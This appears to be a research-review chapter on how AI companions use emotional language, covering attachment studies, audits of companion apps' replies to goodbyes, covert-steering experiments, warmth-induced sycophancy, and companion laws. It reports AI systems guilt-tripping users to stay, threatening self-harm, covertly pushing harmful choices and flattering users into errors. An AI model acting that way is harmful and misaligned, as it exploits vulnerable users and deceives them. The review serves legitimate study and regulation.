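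The results for companionship also depend on a small group of about 130 people (12 per cent of 1,131). The researchers had to divide them further by how intensely they used the app and how much they disclosed. The study didn't vary the chatbots' wording either, so it can't show whether a less sympathetic companion would have been better or worse for them.

Studies that follow people over time can at least show which change came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one such study, which found initial evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them may then worsen it. In another of the study's analyses, however, greater chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later. The researchers call the work exploratory and urge caution.

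*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) examined social media posts in a quasi-experiment, which estimates an effect without random assignment. After using AI companions, people wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships. These changes could mean that people felt worse, or that they were more willing to write about feelings they already had. In interviews, 18 users described both possibilities. Companions made them feel understood and let them rehearse social situations, but some users relied on the companions too much or withdrew from other people.

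### When a companion's personality changes

Users can become attached to a chatbot that doesn't play a romantic character. In the coaching trial, one participant insisted that the exercise chatbot "deserved to have a name" and gave it one. Another was afraid to give it negative feedback in case it got angry. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of the companion app Replika felt that their chatbot had emotional needs they had to meet.

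Someone this attached to an agent may grieve if its personality changes, and users have limited control over whether it does. According to Scientific American, companion apps typically charge $10 to $20 a month for more ways to customize a character's appearance, traits or voice, and Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users. A user who cancels a subscription could therefore lose part of what made the companion feel familiar. A company can also change a character's manner for everyone by replacing the underlying model.

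Evidence on how people react to changes in an agent's personality is limited. In November 2024, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users whether they would be upset if its voice or "personality" changed significantly, and 4,076 people responded. *Investigating Affective Use* reports that both ordinary and heavy users of the voice mode were sensitive to such changes, and that heavy users expected to be slightly more upset. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, so many who disliked the idea may have been thinking of the nuisance of getting used to a different assistant.

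The respondents were also predicting their feelings about something that hadn't happened, and only people who chose to answer a pop-up took part. Researchers could hardly take away people's companions at random, but companies regularly replace their models. Measuring users' moods for a few weeks before and after a planned change would show how upset people actually become and how long it lasts.

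## When emotional language becomes manipulation

Someone who would grieve if an AI companion's personality changed is also easy to keep in conversation. If the companion says it will be lonely without them, they may stay up another hour, whether or not that benefits them. The same sentence could be ordinary affection from a friend, but definitions of manipulation differ on whether it qualifies when software produces it.

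### Four tests and one sad conversation

Emotional steering means choosing language to move a user's feelings in a direction someone else has set. An agent instructed to cheer people up does this too, so steering can't be wrong in itself.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) define manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden objective, often by exploiting biases or emotional vulnerabilities for gain. They contrast it with persuasion, which works openly through logical arguments and ethical appeals. An open appeal to emotion, such as a charity's photograph of a hungry child, does not clearly fit either definition.

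Other definitions focus on users' autonomy or on whose interests a design serves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which describes manipulative designs as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, object to designs that use people's urge to form and maintain relationships to make them act in the product's interest instead of their own.

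These definitions contain four separate tests. To compare them, suppose an agent has instructions to make a user sad and never to mention this, as the robot Sanbot did in two of its conversations. The user says her family has just sold her grandmother's house. The agent replies that it's normal to feel nostalgic and asks what she will miss most, and she starts to cry.

| Test | What it asks | Verdict on this conversation |
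|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Does the agent conceal what it is trying to make the user feel or do? | Manipulation, because the agent conceals its target emotion |
| Bypassed judgement | Does the feeling take the place of the user's own reasoning? | Probably not, because she has a real loss to be sad about and nothing to decide |
| Exploited weakness | Does the agent make use of loneliness, grief or insecurity? | Depends on how painful the loss still is |
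| Operator's interest | Does the operator gain at the user's expense? | Depends on who runs the agent, and why |

The hidden-aim test gives the clearest answer, but it would also count Sanbot's attempts to make people happy as manipulation, since that aim was hidden too. And it would not count a companion's pleas for a user to stay, because their aim is obvious.

Whether the agent bypasses the user's judgement could change within a minute. If it asked the crying user to buy a subscription, she might well decide out of sadness. The operator's-interest test can also give opposite results for the same words. If the agent asks about the house in a laboratory, researchers gain some data and the user loses a few minutes of good mood. If a company's agent asks the same question after the company has noticed that sad users stay longer, the company benefits at her expense.

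For companion apps, the operator's-interest test seems the most useful, because it can separate a companion that consoles users from one that tries to keep them from leaving. But nobody can apply it from a transcript alone. It would also miss an agent that deceives users for what its designers believe is their own good, which the hidden-aim test would catch.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

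People often say goodbye to a companion instead of closing the app without a word. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, the share rose above half. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

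De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps to find out what they do with that chance. GPT-4o wrote four messages in the role of the user, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of the total for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish had none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five.

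About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. This category is the most debatable, since a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" to a guest. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and about one in eight described holding the user back.

The five apps with manipulative replies all earn more when people use them for longer, while the one exception, Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. This is consistent with profit driving the behaviour, but one exception is weak evidence. Among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies even though it showed ads, while Replika had no ads and more than twice Chai's rate.

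In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The researchers then had them say goodbye, and Jessie replied with one of six messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

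| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

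Every appeal kept people longer than the plain farewell. The promise of one more thing drew almost 16 times as many messages, but the ratio is so high mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a plain farewell. They stayed 82 seconds longer after the promise.

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the user said goodbye. In three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent the user softened the exit out of politeness. Some of the extra messages were just polite replies, because "You're leaving already?" calls for an answer, unlike "Take care". The researchers could have measured how many by including a control reply with a harmless question. The participants also had no reason of their own to leave at that moment, because the researchers had told them to say goodbye.

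This experiment measured users' feelings, which many experiments on social agents do not. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five appeals, as people wrote back to complain or correct Jessie. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while how much people expected to enjoy more conversation stayed at about 57. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

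The guilt result may not apply to real companions. Few people feel guilty about leaving a stranger after 15 minutes, but someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might react differently.

People disliked open neediness, and many said it would make them stop using the app. They also rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it made them no more likely to leave for good. This promise also kept people longest, so companies had the least reason to remove it.

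### How steering can arise without intent

A companion app can produce guilt trips that its company never wrote. Suppose the company tests two versions and keeps the one that gets more messages. Promising users one more thing increased messages by 1.31 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula used for earlier experiments, about ten users per version would be enough to detect that increase. The company wouldn't learn from this comparison that users didn't expect to enjoy staying.

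If an app had a million conversations a day and 11.5 per cent of them included a goodbye, an extra 82 seconds after each goodbye would add about 2,600 hours of use per day. A company that selected replies for engagement would therefore favour those that keep users talking after a goodbye, but these figures aren't evidence that any company has done so.

Training on approval can have a similar result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People's slight preference for pleasant replies can then become a strong one in the model. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since assuming that the user is right looks helpful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm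 can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They also note that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

The clinging may also come from the roles the characters play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit used popular characters that the apps displayed, and a character playing a jealous lover may block the door because the role calls for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewell appeals came from developers' instructions, training or something else, and whether designers know how common they are.

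If nobody chose to have the app use guilt, the hidden-aim test doesn't apply, but the operator's-interest test still can, especially once the company has seen what its app writes and decided to keep it.

### Romantic relationships with AI companions

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had used only general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so such relationships are not confined to companion apps.

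Several companions wrote as if they had needs. When one man told ChatGPT, which was playing his companion, that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant said good morning and "I love you" to her companion, which then repeatedly asked whether she meant it. A third had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". These users had known their companions for longer than 15 minutes, and they describe something closer to the guilt that De Freitas and colleagues did not find.

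In the most alarming case, a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book insulted a 21-year-old woman, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. She left anyway, and said she was now scared to try an AI relationship again. The threat exploited her concern for others, though it could hardly have benefited the company.

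A different companion fits the operator's-interest test much better. When its user argued with it, it would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." Even here, we can't tell from the interview whether anyone planned the arguments.

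Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to retain users. The chats show that the companions often did retain them, but the researchers didn't study how the companies built them. The sample was small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all participants chose which excerpts to share. The researchers also asked directly about conflicts. The study is good evidence that such things happen, but it can't show how often.

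Much milder exchanges may also lead to unhealthy attachment. A Carnegie Mellon team suspects that ordinary encouragement can gradually strengthen a user's attachment until the user becomes more open to harmful suggestions (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). The team is examining court documents and simulating conversations but has no results yet.

### Whether emotional language changes what people do

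Staying in a chat costs little. Some experiments have tested whether emotional language also gets people to help, agree or decide differently.

In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2022) showed 220 people online a picture of Kuri, a small home robot, with captions describing its shopping trip. Over 24 steps, Kuri's vision got worse, and the robot asked for help at each step. The captions were funny, sad or neutral. In a sad one, Kuri said it was scary not to be able to see anything.

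People who read the sad version helped for longer before first refusing. Their odds of helping at every step were 3.29 times as high as with the neutral version (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 6.7). The paper calls this a 3.29 times higher probability, which overstates the effect. If 20 per cent of the neutral group had helped at every step, this difference in odds would mean about 45 per cent of the sad group did. The funny version made no significant difference.

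The sad story did not increase the total number of times people agreed to help, because many who refused once agreed again later. It also did not raise their scores on questions such as whether they had felt sorry for the robot. The wording therefore affected when people first refused, but had no detectable effect on what they said they felt. One possible reason is that "scary" also makes the problem sound more serious, and people may help more when the need seems greater. People only had to click "Yes" to help, so the result is weak evidence about how they would respond to requests for money or real effort.

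Matching its questions to students' emotions made the NAO robot seem much more empathetic, but Buracchio and colleagues found that it made the robot no more persuasive. Before and after the robot tried to persuade them, students rated their agreement with six statements, such as that lack of sleep harms academic performance. With only 19 and 15 students in the final groups, however, the study could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. Many students probably also agreed beforehand that sleep is good for them, which left little room for persuasion.

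Sabour and colleagues tested agents that had harmful goals. They assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, the good option was dealing actively with the problem, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. The researchers instructed one agent to help, another to push a harmful option covertly, and a third to do the same using a list of established psychological tactics.

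In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3 per cent with the covert one and 41.5 per cent with the one that had the list. They switched more often in the financial dilemmas, in around 60 per cent of cases with each manipulative agent. For the helpful agent, the abstract gives 35.8 per cent and the main text 28.3 per cent, but both figures are well below 60.

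Most people noticed nothing wrong with the covert agent. In the emotional dilemmas, 86 per cent found it helpful, almost exactly the same share as for the helpful agent. The agent with the list of tactics mostly chose pleasant ones, trying to make the user feel good in 46 per cent of its replies and using guilt in only 5 per cent. Its manipulation may therefore often have looked like kindness.

These results are strong evidence that an agent's hidden goal can change people's decisions, at least hypothetical ones. They are much weaker evidence about emotional language, because the agents differed in their advice as well as their wording. The helpful agent also steered people towards the good option, so part of the gap comes from its help rather than from harm done by the other agents. To isolate the effect of emotional language, Sabour and colleagues would have needed two agents that recommended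 the same bad option, one warmly and one plainly.

### Warm wording and factual errors

An agent designed to be kind can also mislead people. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the warmer replies, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, and asked the original and retrained models factual questions.

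In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages. One question was about the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. According to the paper, a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" instead of rejecting the idea.

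The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, and widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. A sad person who hopes to be told they are right is therefore especially likely to get a comforting but wrong answer. Nobody intended this, and no operator gains from it, yet it can distort the user's judgement more than an obvious guilt trip would.

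Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies to check whether any retraining would have had the same effect. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm had a similar effect to retraining them to be warm, but it was weaker and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. They retrained three models on a similar but larger collection of conversations, once with the original replies and once with the replies made warm. Across three sets of questions that both papers used, their figures give an average accuracy of 66 per cent for the original models, 59 per cent after retraining on the original replies and 60 per cent after retraining on the warm ones. On these figures,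 retraining itself lowered accuracy, and making the replies warm did not lower it further.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. The second used nearly ten times as many conversations, and the accuracy lost from so much retraining could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. The cold versions in the first may have gained accuracy by answering more directly, which would exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

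The second paper also contains some evidence against constant warmth. When the training material was closer to the test questions, all three models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure if they were trained to be warm everywhere than if they were trained to suit their tone to the subject. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73 to 62 per cent, while telling it to save warmth for emotional messages did not lower the score. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports retraining that made models warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. So warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but applying it everywhere often seems to.

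Users may not catch a chatbot's errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which a more conversational chatbot made people less sceptical even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A conversational style is not quite the same as a warm one, but designers often want both.

### The case for emotional language

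Many people would object that human care works in much the same way, and that if this is manipulation, most kindness is too. Nurses choose a soothing tone, friends say they'll miss you, and hardly anyone warns you before trying to cheer you up. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people also soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship.

The objection to the hidden-aim test is a good one, and it is also a reason to be careful with some of the evidence. Chen and Hiniker describe a user who told her companion that she wanted to go out and meet people. The companion agreed that she should, and added that it would always be there for her. They count this as fostering dependence, but a supportive friend might say the same.

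Many users also want emotional language and know what they are getting. One autistic participant felt that his companion understood his family problems, and considered it worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Another felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She said, "I truly felt that I was no longer lonely in that moment." But she knew that the companion had made up the trip, so it would be odd to say that it had deceived her.

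This is a better defence of comforting users than of trying to keep them from leaving. A friend who begs you to stay will miss you, whereas a companion app's owner gains viewing time or a subscription. Therapists also charge for their time, so payment alone doesn't make care manipulative, but a good therapist helps clients reach the point where they can stop coming. Companion apps can also let users leave. None of Flourish's 200 replies to a goodbye was manipulative, which suggests a true rate below 2 per cent.

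Wanting a companion's affection also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does with that affection. The people who stayed to hear one more thing did not expect to enjoy it more, and several users in romantic relationships with their companions objected. One woman told her companion to stop making every conversation sexual, and it answered that this was part of its nature. Another said "Stop" to hers during an imaginary dinner, and it apologised but then started again.

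## Rules and design choices that limit emotional steering

Companion apps don't reliably stop when users tell them to, so lawmakers and developers have begun to set limits. For example, an app might answer "I have to go" with "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the farewell appeals that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and the user might stay out of guilt. Whether the app has broken the law depends mostly on where the user lives and how old they are.

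### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. It applies to anyone who markets or uses an AI system that uses these techniques, whatever kind of agent it is.

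This sounds as if it covers the guilt trip, but *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* points out that the ban is narrower than its nickname suggests. A regulator would have to prove three things:

- **The app used a manipulative or deceptive technique.** "I need you" is arguably deceptive, because the app loses nothing it could miss when the user goes. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban targets subtle manipulation that people don't notice, and this plea is obvious.
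- **The technique materially distorted the user's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide.** In the experiment, people stayed 26 seconds longer after this plea than after a plain farewell. That shows an effect on behaviour, but some of them may just have been polite.
- **Significant harm followed or was likely.** The recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes important adverse effects on psychological health. An extra 26 seconds would not qualify. Months of lost sleep might, if chat logs tied them to the pleas.

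According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate the user. This matters because a companion can learn to plead even if no one at the company chose that behavior. A second ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, so the ban would be hard to apply to a lonely adult.

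The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses software to infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric signals must tell the people affected. Neither duty requires anyone to disclose which emotion an agent is meant to produce. A shop that used Sanbot would have to tell customers that the robot was reading their faces, but not that it was meant to make them sad.

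### California

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer-service bots. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, unless they sustain a relationship or their outputs are "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user", which in theory could include good jokes.

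The law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. The law does not ban guilt trips, so an adult who sued over one would have to show that the operator broke one of the law's duties and that this caused an injury.

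The second law, SB 1119, is much closer to the case. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion from doing any of the following with a user under 18:

- discouraging the child from taking breaks
- claiming to be "capable of emotion"
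- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context

"Please don't leave, I need you!" seems to fall under at least the first two. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable measures, and one bad reply might not be enough. An audit like De Freitas and colleagues' would be useful evidence. An operator whose app answered most goodbyes manipulatively, as PolyBuzz did, would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable. A family suing for emotional harm would have to prove serious distress. Adults get the same protection only if the operator applies it to everyone instead of checking ages.

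These rules on behaviour begin in July 2027, but the law removes the older break reminders for minors when it takes effect in January. Judging by the two texts, children in California will have neither protection for six months.

### New York

New York has also passed two laws. The first, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users at the start, and every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. They must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts. The law still allows these systems to guilt-trip users as long as the notices appear. The notices probably wouldn't make guilt trips much less effective, since people in romantic relationships with AI companions already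 know they are talking to an AI.

The second law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is the strictest here. It covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer-service bots. When the user is a minor or the operator has not checked the user's age, it bans flattery, any suggestion that the agent has human emotions, and outputs framed as the agent's "personal opinions or emotional appeals". To prove a violation, the attorney general would need little more than the transcript and evidence that the operator hadn't established that the user was an adult, and would not have to show harm or intent.

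A rule this broad may also prohibit ordinary kindness and humor. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a bereaved 14-year-old "I'm so sorry" might be suggesting that it has human emotions, and "My puns are terrible" might count as a personal opinion.

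Neither state specifically bans guilt trips aimed at adults whose age the operator has checked, though general consumer protection law might still apply. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly for allegedly deceiving adults.

### China

China's interim measures apply to public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), so they cover companion apps more clearly than parcel-tracking bots. Services may not generate content for minors that could "trigger extreme emotional responses" (Xinhua, 2026, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*). To apply this rule to a plea meant to make a user feel guilty, a regulator would have to show that the plea could provoke something stronger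 than ordinary guilt, which would be much easier to show for a companion's threat to kill itself.

The draft that the regulator published in December 2025 required providers to offer an easy way to exit and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to leave. Under a rule like that, a transcript of a chatbot pleading with a user to stay would be almost enough by itself to show a violation, whatever the user's age.

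### Dates and penalties

*EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, gives the fines for violating the European ban. Mitrani covers New York's first law in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and Duball covers the Chinese measures in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

| Law | In force | Penalty or damages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue | *EU AI Act* |
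| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day | Mitrani |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | An injured user can claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | California Legislature |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Providers are liable for breaches | Duball |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation | New York State Senate |
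| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with the rules on behaviour from 1 July | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | GovBuddy |

### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lets its model Claude appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the hidden-aim test. Claude also may not exploit users' emotions against their interests, even if the company running the app asks it to. Telling a user "I need you" would break both rules.

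On reliance, the constitution allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has had a section on real-world ties, which says models should support users' connections with other people, even when a user treats the model as a companion. Humour gets much less attention. The constitution says Claude should be able to play and have fun where appropriate, but leaves Claude to judge when that is.

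These documents describe the companies' aims, which their models don't always meet. The ChatGPT companion that expressed worry about losing a tired student did little to support his ties to other people, though that chat may predate the section. App makers can also use models from developers other than these companies.

### Design choices and their evidence

Researchers have directly tested only one of the main proposals, which is that the agent accept a user's goodbye. People left sooner after a plain farewell than after any appeal to stay, and open pleas put them off the app, so a company might gain from dropping them. A simple safeguard would detect a goodbye and block any reply that gives the user a reason to stay. Nobody has measured whether people feel better after using such an app for a month.

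Users may rarely reach the time limits in the new laws. SB 1119 will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, no adult averaged more than 28 minutes a day, so most would not have reached these limits or seen a reminder set for three hours. Heavy users of companion apps may be different.

Telling users which emotion an agent is trying to evoke is still only a proposal. In the study by Dragut and colleagues, the robot Sanbot hid this from all participants. Telling half of them could have tested the effect of disclosure. Disclosure might weaken the agent's emotional effect, as seems to have happened with the viewer who guessed that a voice assistant's jokes were meant to win trust. In an experiment, it could also make the effect look larger than it is by revealing which answer the researcher wants.

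The evidence for letting people choose an agent's tone is only indirect. Shi and colleagues found that choice matters, but their participants chose a listener, not a tone. A direct test would ask everyone which tone they wanted and then give a random half of them a different one. A single setting also might not suit a user every day, as one stressed participant in the exercise-coaching trial found. And letting users choose the tone doesn't protect someone who picks a jealous character.

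Because agents often misread emotions, asking how someone feels before joking seems safer than guessing. PAIR's users valued clarifying questions, but no experiment in the earlier sections compared jokes with and without such a question first. In New York, the question could break the law because, from January, operators may not let an agent ask minors unprompted questions about their emotions. Asking "Do you want to hear a joke?" would probably be allowed and might work nearly as well.

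Researchers already measure users' well-being as well as the time they spend, but using well-being to decide what an app should do is mostly a proposal. An app could start by asking users about their mood right after a chat, but a model trained to raise that score might learn to flatter them. Flattery is less likely to reduce loneliness and dependence over several weeks, which the ChatGPT trial measured.

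The laws don't require this kind of measurement. From July 2027, SB 243 will make operators report how often they refer users to crisis services, but that count gives little information about how other users feel. Nobody appears to have tested whether an app tuned for its users' well-being leaves them happier than one tuned for time spent in the app.
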